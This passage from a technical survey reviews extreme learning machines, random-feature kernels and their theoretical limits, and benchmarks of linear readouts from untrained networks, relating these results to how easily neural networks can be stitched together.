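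Perfilieva and colleagues proved a replacement that allows a wider range of activation functions but requires the training inputs to be linearly independent. This is a strong requirement, because a linear readout of linearly independent inputs can already reproduce any targets without a hidden layer. Neither the corners of the square nor 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each meet it. *Probing a theoretical framework for a Photonic Extreme Learning Machine* (2025) still repeats the original theorem, along with the outline of its proof, as the basis for an extreme learning machine built with optical hardware.

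The choice of activation function matters. ReLUs, for example, are not analytic, and a ReLU without a bias outputs zero on half of the plane. If the weights in the XOR example come from a standard normal distribution, four ReLUs fail to fit the targets in 19 draws out of 64, or about 30% of the time, usually because all four output zero at the same corner. With eight ReLUs, the failure rate drops to 1.6%.

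Perfilieva and colleagues found a similar pattern in a harder case, with 400 points on a line whose targets often change sign between close neighbours. Networks with 400 sigmoid units or 400 ReLUs did not come close to fitting the targets, but 8,000 ReLUs reproduced all 400. They took the sigmoid result as a refutation of the theorem, but rounding error is a more likely explanation. Random sigmoids are so similar over a short interval that the columns of $H$ are nearly linearly dependent, and such a matrix can be invertible in exact arithmetic but too close to singular for a computer to invert accurately.

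### Universal approximation

The interpolation theorem concerns a finite list of inputs. A second result covers all inputs in a bounded region. Huang, Chen and Siew (2006), in *Universal approximation using incremental constructive feedforward networks with random hidden nodes*, set out to show that a network can approximate any continuous function even if nobody tunes its hidden units. Huang (2015), in *What are Extreme Learning Machines?*, states the result as follows. Let $h_1, h_2, \dots$ be random hidden units with a nonconstant, piecewise continuous activation function. If networks of such units could approximate every continuous function $f$ when all their weights were tunable, then with probability one there are output weights for which

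$$\lim_{d \to \infty} \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i h_i - f \Big\| = 0.$$

The "if" clause excludes polynomials, which fail even with tuning. *Incremental extreme learning machine* (Chen, 2008) gives more concrete conditions on $g$. For units that apply $g$ to a weighted sum, $g$ can be any bounded, nonconstant, piecewise continuous function. For radial basis units, whose output depends on the distance from a centre, $g$ must be piecewise continuous and integrable.

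Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2012) showed in *Extreme Learning Machine for Regression and Multiclass Classification* that a linear readout of enough random features can separate classes of any shape, on new inputs as well as training inputs, provided each class occupies a closed region and the regions do not overlap. Under those conditions, some continuous function equals 1 on the first region, 2 on the second and so on, and a wide enough random layer can approximate it. This result is much closer than the interpolation theorem to what the rival explanation of stitching requires.

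The result only establishes that good output weights exist. It does not give the number of units required, and the weights that a pseudoinverse computes from a finite training set may be quite different from the good ones. *Stochastic Configuration Networks* (2017) reports that, under certain conditions on the rate of convergence, networks built one random unit at a time can fail when the units' weights always come from the same fixed range. Researchers have generally assumed that a random layer must be much wider than the input, but Andrecut (2024), in *Residual Random Neural Networks*, obtained good classification with a width of the same order as the input dimension, provided that this dimension was reasonably high.

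### The early benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compared their method with backpropagation and with support vector machines (SVMs), which fit the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The table gives the 2006 classification results. The last column shows the test accuracy of a backpropagation network, except for forest cover, where backpropagation ran out of memory and the column shows an SVM's accuracy instead.

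| Task | Training examples $N$ | Random units $d$ | $N/d$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Rival's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 576 | 20 | 29 | 78.7% | 77.6% | 74.7% |
| Image segmentation | 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| Satellite images | 4,400 | 500 | 8.8 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 82.3% |
| Shuttle control | 43,500 | 50 | 870 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
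| Forest cover | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 92.4% | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Training was fast for its time, taking 1.6 minutes for the forest cover network, compared with more than eleven hours for the SVM. The comparisons with backpropagation call for some caution. The backpropagation networks reached 95% accuracy on the satellite training data but only 82% on the test data, which suggests overfitting that better settings might have reduced. The problems are also small by current standards, with 8 to 54 input values per example.

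Every ratio in the fourth column is far above Cover's threshold of 2, so a readout from these features had practically no chance of fitting arbitrary labels. None of the networks fitted its training set perfectly either. Huang and colleagues also trained a network with 20 random units on 5,000 noisy samples of the function $\sin(x)/x$. The typical training error was 0.115, almost exactly the standard deviation of the added noise, while the error on noise-free test data was 0.010, so the network had learned the function rather than the noise. Perfilieva and colleagues object, with some justice, that such results have nothing to do with the interpolation theorem, which concerns exact fits. That makes the results more relevant to stitching, because labels or values could be read from random features on new data, and Cover's counting argument cannot explain why.

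### Ridge regularization

With more units, the pseudoinverse starts to fit noise. Where the columns of $H$ are nearly dependent, it needs very large output weights to reproduce small differences between targets, and those weights magnify any small change in the input. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In 2012 Huang and colleagues put the method in this form, minimising

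$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \tfrac{C}{2}\|H\beta - T\|^2,$$

where a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The solution is

$$\beta = \Big(\frac{I}{C} + H^\top H\Big)^{-1} H^\top T.$$

In the first XOR network, setting $C = 1$ shrinks every output weight by a fifth, to $(-0.4, 0.4, -0.4, 0.4)$. The outputs become $\pm0.8$ instead of $\pm1$, so the fit is no longer exact, but all four signs are still correct.

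Regularization made very wide layers practical. The 2012 experiments used 1,000 random units on each of 36 data sets, including one with only 72 leukaemia samples, and 3,000 sigmoid units for the four points of XOR. Huang and colleagues reported accuracy similar to that of SVMs on regression and two-class problems, and better on problems with several classes. They also found that the exact width hardly mattered once it was large enough. So the readout can succeed on both sides of Cover's threshold, as long as its weights stay small.

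### Earlier networks with random weights

Training only the output layer predates the name "extreme learning machine". Frank Rosenblatt's multilayer perceptrons had a random hidden layer around 1960. Schmidt, Kraaijveld and Duin (1992), in *Feedforward neural networks with random weights*, studied essentially the same network as the 2006 paper, with an added output bias. Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, concluded that the method did not need a new name and listed other predecessors. In 1988, Broomhead and Lowe fixed the hidden units of radial basis networks and solved for the output weights with a pseudoinverse. In the 1990s, Pao and colleagues developed the random vector functional-link network, which differs only in having direct connections from input to output.

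Huang replied that Broomhead and Lowe had chosen only the centres of their units at random, not the widths. Huang later added that Igelnik and Pao, in their 1995 proof of universal approximation, computed the biases from the training data, so not every hidden parameter was random. These differences are real but narrow, and they concern who proved what. 37steps' *PRTools Contents*, a guide to a pattern recognition toolbox, cites papers from both sides, the 1992 and the 2006 ones, for its random-network classifier. The classifier defaults to one hidden unit for every five training examples, up to 100 units, which keeps it far from an exact fit.

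### Exact fits and new inputs

The two XOR networks give the same outputs at the four corners but are different functions. The first computes $\tfrac12(|x-2y| - |2x+y|)$ and the second $\tfrac12(|x-y| - |x+y|)$. At the new point $(1, -0.25)$, the first gives $-0.125$ and the second $+0.25$, so they assign it to opposite classes. The second network's class boundaries are the two coordinate axes, and the first network's are the same lines turned clockwise by about 18 degrees, so the networks disagree in about 20% of all directions from the origin.

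If the true rule is that the signs of the coordinates differ, the second network is right everywhere off the axes and the first is wrong a fifth of the time. If the true rule has the tilted boundaries, the reverse holds. Both networks fit the training set perfectly, so the training set can't show which rule is true. The interpolation theorem can't either, because it holds for every set of targets, including random ones. The forest cover network was right on 90% of 481,012 new examples. Explaining that result requires knowing which rules a readout of random features tends to learn from a finite sample, which is a subject of kernel theory.

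## Random features as kernels: when the readout works on new data

A readout of random features predicts new labels well when inputs with the same label tend to have similar feature vectors. Similarity here is measured by the inner product, because a ridge-regularized readout's predictions depend on the features only through the inner products between pairs of feature vectors. In a wide random layer, these inner products are almost the same for every draw of the weights. As the width grows, they approach a fixed function of the two inputs, called the layer's kernel.

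As before, $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of random features. Each input has $m$ values, where $m$ is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### The kernel of a random layer

For random units of the form $g(w\cdot x+b)$, as in an extreme learning machine, the kernel is the expected product of one unit's outputs for two inputs:

$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{w,b}\big[g(w\cdot x+b)\,g(w\cdot x'+b)\big].$$

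If we divide the output of each of the $d$ units by $\sqrt{d}$, the inner product of two feature vectors is

$$\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x') = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} g(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,g(w_i\cdot x'+b_i).$$

This is an average over $d$ independent draws, so it approaches $k(x,x')$ as the layer gets wider.

For ReLU units with standard normal weights and no bias, the expectation has a closed form:

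$$k(x,x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. This is the arc-cosine kernel (of order one), which Cho and Saul named in 2009. For two inputs of length 1, it equals 0.5 when they point the same way, 0.16 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Similar inputs therefore have similar random ReLU features. High dimension and randomness alone do not guarantee this. A feature map could instead give every possible image its own independently drawn random vector. With enough dimensions, a readout could still reproduce any training labels. But the expected inner product between the features of any two different images would be zero, so a new image's features would carry no information about its label, and the readout would do no better than chance on new images.

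### Why two random draws give nearly the same predictor

With $\lambda = 1/C$, the ridge solution from the previous section can take two equivalent forms:

$$\beta = (H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top T = H^\top(HH^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}T.$$

They are equal because $(H^\top H+\lambda I)H^\top = H^\top(HH^\top+\lambda I)$. From the second form, the prediction for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x_j), \qquad a = (HH^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}T.$$

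The entries of $HH^\top$ are inner products between the training examples' feature vectors, so the individual features no longer appear. Replacing every inner product with the kernel gives kernel ridge regression. Ridge regression on random features converges to kernel ridge regression as the number of features grows, a fact used in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019). Two independent draws of a wide layer therefore give nearly the same predictor, even though no unit in one draw matches a unit in the other.

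In the XOR example, the two four-unit networks from the previous section fitted all four corners but disagreed in about 20% of directions. For infinitely many ReLU units with standard normal weights, the kernel is 1 between a corner and itself, $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ between neighbouring corners and 0 between opposite corners. Without a penalty, the coefficients $a_j$ are $\pm 1/(1-2/\pi) \approx \pm 2.75$, with the same signs as the targets. Reflecting the plane across either axis swaps the two classes, so the predictor must be zero on both axes, which are its only class boundaries. At the point $(1,-0.25)$, where the small networks gave $-0.125$ and $+0.25$, the predictor gives $+0.34$, and very wide random networks would nearly all agree on this answer.

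If two layers have the same inner products for every pair of inputs, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) turns one set of feature vectors into the other. Two wide random layers of the same design have nearly the same inner products, so a rotation of this kind approximately aligns their features even though neither layer has been trained. This doesn't apply to an untrained sender and a trained receiver, because training changes the receiver's kernel.

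### Random Fourier features

The construction also works in reverse, starting from a kernel and finding random features for it. Rahimi and Recht did this in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to speed up kernel methods, which could take days to train on half a million examples.

They considered kernels that depend only on the difference $x-x'$. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of this kind is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If the kernel equals 1 at $x=x'$, the measure is a probability distribution $p$, and

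$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[\cos(w\cdot(x-x'))\big].$$

The cosine of a difference expands into products:

$$\cos(w\cdot(x-x')) = \cos(w\cdot x)\cos(w\cdot x') + \sin(w\cdot x)\sin(w\cdot x').$$

Each random vector $w$ gives two features, $\cos(w\cdot x)$ and $\sin(w\cdot x)$. The dot product of this pair at $x$ with the same pair at $x'$ has the kernel as its expected value. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, the distribution $p$ of $w$ is the standard normal. A single feature $\sqrt2\cos(w\cdot x+b)$, which is a random unit with a cosine activation, also works if $b$ is uniform on $[0,2\pi]$.

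Let $D$ be the number of random vectors, so that there are $2D$ features. For one pair of inputs, the probability that the average differs from the kernel by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 1,000 random vectors, an error of 0.1 or more has a probability of at most 1.3%. Rahimi and Recht also bounded the largest error over all pairs in a region of diameter $R$:

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{x,x'}\big|\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')-k(x,x')\big|\ge\varepsilon\Big] \le 2^8\Big(\frac{\sigma_p R}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\exp\Big(-\frac{D\varepsilon^2}{4(m+2)}\Big),$$

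where $\sigma_p^2$ is the expected squared length of $w$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the required $D$ grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many features. The bound is cautious. With 3,072 input values and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent only reaches $-1$ at about 1.2 million random vectors.

In their experiments, a few hundred random vectors were often enough. The table compares ridge regression on random Fourier features with exact SVMs. The errors for the two regression tasks are relative to the size of the true values.

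| Task | Examples | $D$ | Test error, random features | Test error, exact SVM | Training time, random features | Training time, exact SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (regression) | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 11% | 20 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Census (regression) | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 9% | 36 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Adult (classification) | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.1% | 9 seconds | 7 minutes |
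| Forest cover (classification) | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% | 71 minutes | 44 hours |

Fourier features clearly failed on the forest cover data. Rahimi and Recht also tested a second kind of random feature there, which divides the input space with randomly placed grids and records the cell that contains each input. These features matched the SVM's 2.2% error after 25 minutes of training, while Fourier features made about five times as many errors with the same linear readout. The choice of random features matters because it determines the kernel, and the kernel determines which labels are easy to learn.

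### Which labels are easy

Suppose we replace a function's value at each input with a weighted average over all inputs, using the kernel as the weight. The average hardly changes a function that varies slowly between similar inputs, but it largely cancels one that keeps changing sign between them. An eigenfunction $e_j$ is a function that this operation only rescales, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue $\sigma_j$:

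$$\int k(x,z)\,e_j(z)\,d\rho(z) = \sigma_j\,e_j(x),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the inputs. Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues therefore depend on the data as well as on the random layer.

The kernel can be written as $k(x,x') = \sum_j \sigma_j e_j(x)e_j(x')$, so a very wide random layer is equivalent to a layer whose features are $\sqrt{\sigma_j}\,e_j(x)$. To produce the function $c\,e_j$, a readout needs a weight of $c/\sqrt{\sigma_j}$ on that feature, which adds $c^2/\sigma_j$ to the ridge penalty. Labels made up of eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues need only small weights. Given plenty of data, ridge regression keeps a share

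$$\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}$$

of each component, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty per training example. It learns components with eigenvalues well above $\lambda$ almost fully and mostly ignores those well below it.

The four corners of the square have a small version of this structure. Their kernel matrix has four eigenvectors, each of which is a labelling of the corners. Here the penalty is $\lambda = 1$ for the whole set of corners:

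| Labelling | Eigenvalue | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| All four corners the same | 1.64 | 62% |
| Left against right | 1.00 | 50% |
| Top against bottom | 1.00 | 50% |
| Opposite corners against the other two (XOR) | 0.36 | 27% |

XOR is the hardest because every corner differs from both of its neighbours. With a Gaussian kernel and inputs spread evenly along a long line, the eigenfunctions are approximately waves, and the eigenvalue for frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-\omega^2/2}$. The eigenvalue for $\omega=4$ is about 1,800 times smaller than the one for $\omega=1$.

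This explains how a readout can succeed far above Cover's threshold. If the inputs of each class form clusters separated by gaps, the label changes only in the gaps, so it varies slowly in the kernel's sense. Coin-toss labels, by contrast, spread over all the eigenfunctions, with most of their weight on those with small eigenvalues.

### How many random features are enough

A finite random layer only approximates its kernel, but Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ features are enough to match the error rate of full kernel ridge regression on $N$ training examples. Earlier theory suggested that the number of features had to grow in proportion to $N$. With a ridge penalty of $1/\sqrt{N}$ per example, the random-feature model's expected squared error exceeds that of the best function in the kernel's space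 by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$.

For 50,000 images, $\sqrt{N}\log N$ is about 2,400 features, or about 21 examples per feature, though the theorem's constants could change this considerably. Cover's threshold for memorization is 2 examples per feature, so good prediction can require far fewer features than memorization.

When eigenvalues fall quickly, the error can fall almost as fast as $1/N$. This takes between about $\sqrt{N}$ and about $N$ features, depending on how strongly the target concentrates on the leading eigenfunctions. Choosing the random features to suit the data can reduce the number further. Rudi and Rosasco tested their predictions on artificial one-dimensional problems with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They counted the features needed to come within 5% of kernel regression's excess error, and the counts matched the theory to within one standard deviation.

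The theorem compares the readout with the best function in the kernel's space. If that function predicts the labels poorly, the readout can match it and still be of little use. The theorem also assumes that a best function exists in that space, which excludes targets that can only be approached with larger and larger weights.

### Separating whole classes

Another kind of guarantee depends on the geometry of the classes instead of on eigenfunctions. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved that two random ReLU layers, if wide enough, make two bounded classes of inputs linearly separable with high probability when the classes are at least a distance $\delta$ apart. Each class can have any shape and contain infinitely many points. The layers' weights are normally distributed, and their biases are uniform over a sufficiently wide range.

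Their proof covers each class with small balls and follows the balls through the network:

1. Each unit in the first layer defines a random hyperplane and outputs zero on one side of it. For any two points from opposite classes, some units will output zero for the negative point and a positive number for the other. These units make it possible to separate each negative ball from the entire positive class, though each ball may need a different hyperplane.
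2. In the second layer, some random units happen to be active on a particular negative ball and zero on the whole positive class. With enough units, every negative ball has some of these. Adding up their outputs gives a positive number for every negative input and zero for every positive one, so a single hyperplane separates the classes.

The second step is the expensive one, since a random hyperplane may have only a tiny chance of separating a ball from a whole class. The chance depends on the mean width of the classes,

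$$w(\mathcal{X}) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}} u\cdot x\Big],$$

where $u$ is a standard normal vector. A ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions has a mean width of about $\sqrt{m}$. If the ball lies in a subspace of $s$ dimensions, its mean width is only about $\sqrt{s}$, however large $m$ is. The sufficient number of units in the second layer grows exponentially with the square of the mean width, which means exponentially in $m$ in the worst case but only in $s$ for classes confined to a few such subspaces.

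Because the result covers entire classes, one hyperplane correctly labels every input in them, including new ones. That hyperplane still has to be found from a finite sample, which is easier when the margin between the classes is large. The margin guaranteed by the theorem shrinks exponentially as the mean width grows. The exponent in the bound also contains a factor of $\delta^{-8}$, so halving the distance $\delta$ multiplies the exponent by at least 256. Dirksen and colleagues expect that better proofs could improve the dependence on $\delta$.

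Liu and Yang (2026) extended the guarantee to some unbounded classes in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*. Each class must be a finite union of closed convex pieces, and the pieces of opposite classes must satisfy a condition on the directions in which they extend. The width sufficient for both layers grows at most linearly with the intrinsic dimension when the other geometric quantities are fixed. They also credit Ghosal and colleagues with proving that a single random layer is enough for bounded classes.

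Their experiments used four flat, disc-like sets in 1,024 dimensions, arranged in an XOR pattern. They looked for layer widths that separated the entire sets in at least 190 of 200 random draws. When the sets were very narrow in all but a few directions, 8 units in the first layer and 12 in the second were enough. The widest sets required 56 and 256. The shape of the sets mattered more than their intrinsic dimension. When they raised that dimension from 32 to 512 and narrowed the sets to keep the mean-width measure constant, 16 and 24 units were enough every time.

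Liu and Yang also found a simple case in which random layers fail at any finite width and depth. Three horizontal strips in the plane start at the vertical axis and extend forever to the right. The middle strip, with heights from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, is one class, and the strips from 1 to 2 and from $-2$ to $-1$ are the other. Two hand-chosen ReLUs can separate the classes by computing $|x_2|$, the distance from the horizontal axis. But in a random network, almost every weight vector has some horizontal component. Far enough to the right, no unit switches between active and inactive across the strips, so the whole network is affine there. For large $t$, the features of $(t,0)$ in the middle strip are therefore exactly halfway between those of $(t,1)$ and $(t,-1)$ in the outer strips. No hyperplane can put the midpoint on one side and both endpoints on the other.

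Pixel values are bounded, so no image class extends infinitely far. But very long strips would presumably still require very wide random layers, because most random units depend on horizontal position and very few depend on height alone.

### Only low-degree polynomials

Ghorbani and colleagues showed how severe the limits can be when the inputs have no low-dimensional structure. They took inputs uniformly distributed on a sphere in $m$ dimensions. If the number of random features $d$ is well above $m^\ell$ but well below $m^{\ell+1}$, the readout can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most $\ell$. Even with unlimited training data, the remaining squared error is approximately

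$$\|f_{>\ell}\|^2,$$

the squared size of the part of the target with degree above $\ell$. This holds for each particular target function, not only for the worst one.

On the sphere, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and there are roughly $m^k/k!$ independent ones of degree $k$. A random unit has no preferred direction, so its degree-$k$ component is spread evenly over all of them. Fewer than about $m^k$ units cover only a small fraction of the space of degree-$k$ polynomials, so they miss nearly all of a typical one. The error therefore falls in steps as $d$ grows, with a drop near each whole power of $m$.

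The same limit applies to the number of examples. With infinitely many features but only $N$ examples, where $N$ is between $m^\ell$ and $m^{\ell+1}$, no kernel method whose kernel is unchanged by rotations can learn more than the degree-$\ell$ part of the target. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated the limit on the number of features with a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. With 20 to 100 input dimensions, random ReLU features did no better than always predicting the average.

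If images were spread uniformly over a sphere, a random sender would need millions of units in a layer for a readout to learn even quadratic labels, because 3,072 pixel values give about 4.7 million independent quadratic functions.

A readout of ReLU units without biases also can't represent a purely cubic label, such as one proportional to $x_1x_2x_3$, at any width. Since $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$, every such readout is the sum of a linear function and an even function (one with equal values at $x$ and $-x$). Random biases or a shifted activation function solve this problem.

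### Low-dimensional data

Real images are far from uniform. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, modelled them with a signal part in $s$ dimensions and a noise part in the remaining ones. The label depends only on the signal, and the signal varies $r$ times as much as the noise in each direction. They proved that the performance of kernel ridge regression then depends on an effective dimension,

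$$m_{\text{eff}} = \max(s,\ m/r^2),$$

which takes the place of $m$ in the limit on the number of examples.

For example, if $m = 3{,}072$, $s = 30$ and $r = 10$, the effective dimension is about 31, so learning quadratic labels takes somewhat more than $31^2 \approx 960$ examples instead of more than nine million. The theorem strictly applies in the limit of very large dimensions, but the example shows how much this kind of structure can help. The main requirement is that the images vary most in the directions that determine the label.

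The 2020 paper tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A fully trained network with 4,096 hidden units, a random-feature model with 321,126 units and the corresponding kernel methods all had similar accuracy on the original pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues then added noise to the fine detail of both the training and the test pictures, which left the coarse shapes intact but made the data vary in many more directions. The accuracy of the random features and kernels fell rapidly, while that of the trained network fell much less. Labels may therefore be readable from a random sender largely because the strongest variation in the images happens to be informative about the class.

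### A single ReLU neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, chose the simplest possible nonlinear target, the output of one ReLU neuron,

$$f^*(x) = \max(0,\ w^*\cdot x+b^*),$$

with normally distributed inputs. The weight vector $w^*$ has length $m^3$. They proved that there is a bias $b^*$ for which, with high probability over the draw of the features, a readout can only bring the mean squared error down to 1/50 if

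$$d\cdot\max_i|\beta_i| \ \ge\ \frac{e^{cm}}{200\,m^4}$$

for some constant $c>0$. Either the number of features or the size of the readout's weights must be exponential in the input dimension. The random features can be the outputs of a network of any depth, provided that its first layer applies a random linear map and its outputs are not themselves exponentially large.

A linear version shows the basic difficulty. If the target is $w^*\cdot x$ with $w^*$ of length 1, and the features are at most $m/2$ random linear functions, the readout can only produce linear functions whose weight vectors lie in a random subspace. With high probability, a large part of $w^*$ lies outside that subspace, so the squared error is at least $\tfrac14$.

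In the nonlinear case, Yehudai and Shamir add up about $6m^2$ ReLU neurons with the same direction $w^*$ and different biases to make a wave that oscillates rapidly along that direction. If $w^*$ is random, any function fixed in advance has an exponentially small average correlation with the wave. Features drawn independently of $w^*$ are therefore almost uncorrelated with the wave, and a readout with moderate weights cannot reproduce it. Such a readout must fail to approximate at least one of the ReLU neurons well, because if it could approximate them all, adding up the approximations would reproduce the wave. Since the distributions of the inputs and the random weights have no preferred direction, the result holds for every direction of $w^*$.

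The theorem's error threshold of 1/50 is strict, because a neuron with a weight vector of length $m^3$ can have enormous outputs. The polynomial result of Ghorbani and colleagues gives a milder limit for a neuron with a weight vector of length 1. With no bias and inputs on the sphere, the best linear function leaves about 27% of the variance of the neuron's output unexplained, and the best quadratic function leaves about 3%. A random layer can therefore get fairly close, but it needs a very large number of units, well over $m^2$. By comparison, gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target from roughly $m\log m$ examples.

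Whether $f^*(x)$ is zero or positive is a linear classification of the inputs, which is easy to learn, but the precise value of $f^*(x)$ is hard to reproduce with random features. This difference matters for stitching because a connector trained on the task loss may need only the class, whereas direct matching at the first layer would require it to reproduce this kind of neuron. There is thus a theoretical reason to expect that a random sender could supply a label to the receiver without being able to supply the receiver's own features.

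### Learned features against any fixed features

On some tasks, replacing random features with better-chosen fixed ones is not enough. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) constructed a family of labelling rules that a two-layer ReLU network can learn by gradient training but that no fixed feature map of comparable size can represent. Earlier results of this kind held only for particular input distributions, whereas this network succeeds under every distribution. The result settled a question that Feldman and colleagues had posed the same year.

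The inputs consist of $q$ blocks of $q^2$ bits. Each block has its own condition, such as "bit 3 is on and bit 8 is off", and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. A feature map from which a linear readout can represent every such rule needs at least $2^{cq}$ dimensions, for some constant $c>0$. The network learns any of the rules to a chosen error $\varepsilon$ in a number of operations of at most

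$$\exp\!\big(O(q^{2/3}\log^2(q/\varepsilon))\big),$$

which is far smaller when $q$ is large.

Most of the learning happens in one noisy gradient step on the hidden layer. That step makes some neurons respond to the number of bits in a block that violate a set of requirements. Linear combinations of these neurons' outputs approximate the conditions for each block. The remaining training keeps the hidden layer fixed and fits only a readout, as with random features, so the advantage over random features comes from the single gradient step.

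The comparison is somewhat uneven. The lower bound applies to a feature map that must represent every rule in the family exactly on every input, while the network only has to learn one rule approximately. The network also starts with its neurons divided into blocks that match the problem. Barzilai rules out a fixed representation of any reasonable size from which a readout can recover every rule. A fixed representation could still do well on one of these rules for a favourable distribution of inputs.

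### What a "rich" representation has to provide

With enough features, labels can be read from almost any rich representation of the training data. For new data, the representation must also represent inputs with the same label similarly, so that the label falls mainly on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and it must have enough features to approximate those eigenfunctions. Many random layers meet both conditions when the classes are well separated and the data vary mainly in a few informative directions. The same layers can fail on a quadratic label if the data vary equally in all directions.

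The analysis also applies to trained senders, since the inner product of any frozen layer's activations is a kernel. Training on a classification task tends to move the activations of same-class inputs closer together, which raises the eigenvalues of the class labels. In the extreme case, all images of a class have identical activations, and the activations of different classes are linearly independent. The only functions with nonzero eigenvalues are then combinations of the class labels. A readout needs very few examples to recover the class from such a layer, but no readout can distinguish images of the same class.

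## What linear readouts recover from untrained networks

Readouts of random layers usually do much better than readouts of the raw input, but worse than trained networks. The gap to trained networks depends heavily on the task, and is often 5 to 12 percentage points on small photographs and more than 50 on ImageNet.

Both comparisons are necessary. If a readout can already recover a label from the pixels, its success on random layers is no evidence that those layers contribute anything. An accuracy well above chance may still be far too low to explain a successful stitch.

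### Images

Jarrett and colleagues reached 53% accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with a linear classifier on one layer of random filters. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2%. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) set out to explain why random filters did almost as well as trained ones. The networks they tested slide random filters over the image, square the responses and add up the squares within each neighbourhood. A linear SVM then predicts the class from these sums.

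On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the SVM scored 28.2% on raw pixels, 53.2% on features from the best random network and 59.5% on features from the best trained one. Training improved all 11 designs, but many trained networks still did worse than random networks with different filter and pooling sizes. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a single layer of 48 random filters reached 95.2%, compared with 94.4% for a trained convolutional network of the time and 97.2% for the best method.

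Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, compared random and learned filters within one system. They matched every 6 × 6 patch of a colour CIFAR-10 image against 1,600 filters. Each filter had two ReLU outputs with a fixed threshold, one for positive matches and one for negative. Averaging each output over each quarter of the image gave 12,800 features. In cross-validation, filters with purely random weights reached 73.2% accuracy, and the best learned filters reached 79.4%. Filters copied from random patches of the training images reached 78.1%, closing most of the gap without any optimisation. Only the selection of these patches is random, because their content includes the edges and colours of real photographs.

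Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of patch filters on a much larger scale in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. With 256,000 filters and mirror images added to the training set, a linear classifier reached 85.6% accuracy.

Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test, on ImageNet, in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*. Each feature was the single output of a separate, randomly initialised ResNet-18. A readout of 4,096 features classified 10.3% of test images correctly, and a readout of 31,568 features classified 12.2% correctly.

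| Data | Random features | Raw pixels | Random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greyscale (Saxe and colleagues) | Best of 11 one-layer designs | 28.2% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (Coates and Ng) | 1,600 random filters | not reported | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (Recht and colleagues) | 256,000 patch filters | not reported | 85.6% | 93% to 97% |
| ImageNet (Amid and colleagues) | 31,568 network outputs | 3.4% | 12.2% | about 69% |

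The last trained figure comes from Alain and Bengio's readout of a ResNet-50, and the other trained figures come from the same papers as the random results. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so even the ImageNet readout recovers a good deal of information about the class, though it is too inaccurate to be useful as a classifier. Replacing the linear readout with a two-layer network raised ImageNet accuracy only to 15.2%, so the readout's linearity is not the main limitation.

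The CIFAR-10 shortfall limits how much of easy stitching random features can explain. If a connector could only decode the label as well as the best of these readouts, and the receiver added no useful processing, a ResNet with 93% accuracy would have a stitching penalty of seven or eight points. Bansal and colleagues found penalties of at most about three points between trained networks. The label can be read from random features, but not accurately enough to account for such low penalties. The remaining accuracy has to come from the senders' training or from further computation in the receiver.

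Recht and colleagues also collected about 2,000 new images by the procedure that had produced CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell for every classifier, from 93% to about 85% for typical ResNets and from 85.6% to 73.1% for the best random-patch classifier. The larger drop doesn't mean that random features are unusually fragile. The new accuracies of all 30 classifiers lie close to a straight line,

$$\text{new} \approx 1.62 \times \text{original} - 65.5,$$

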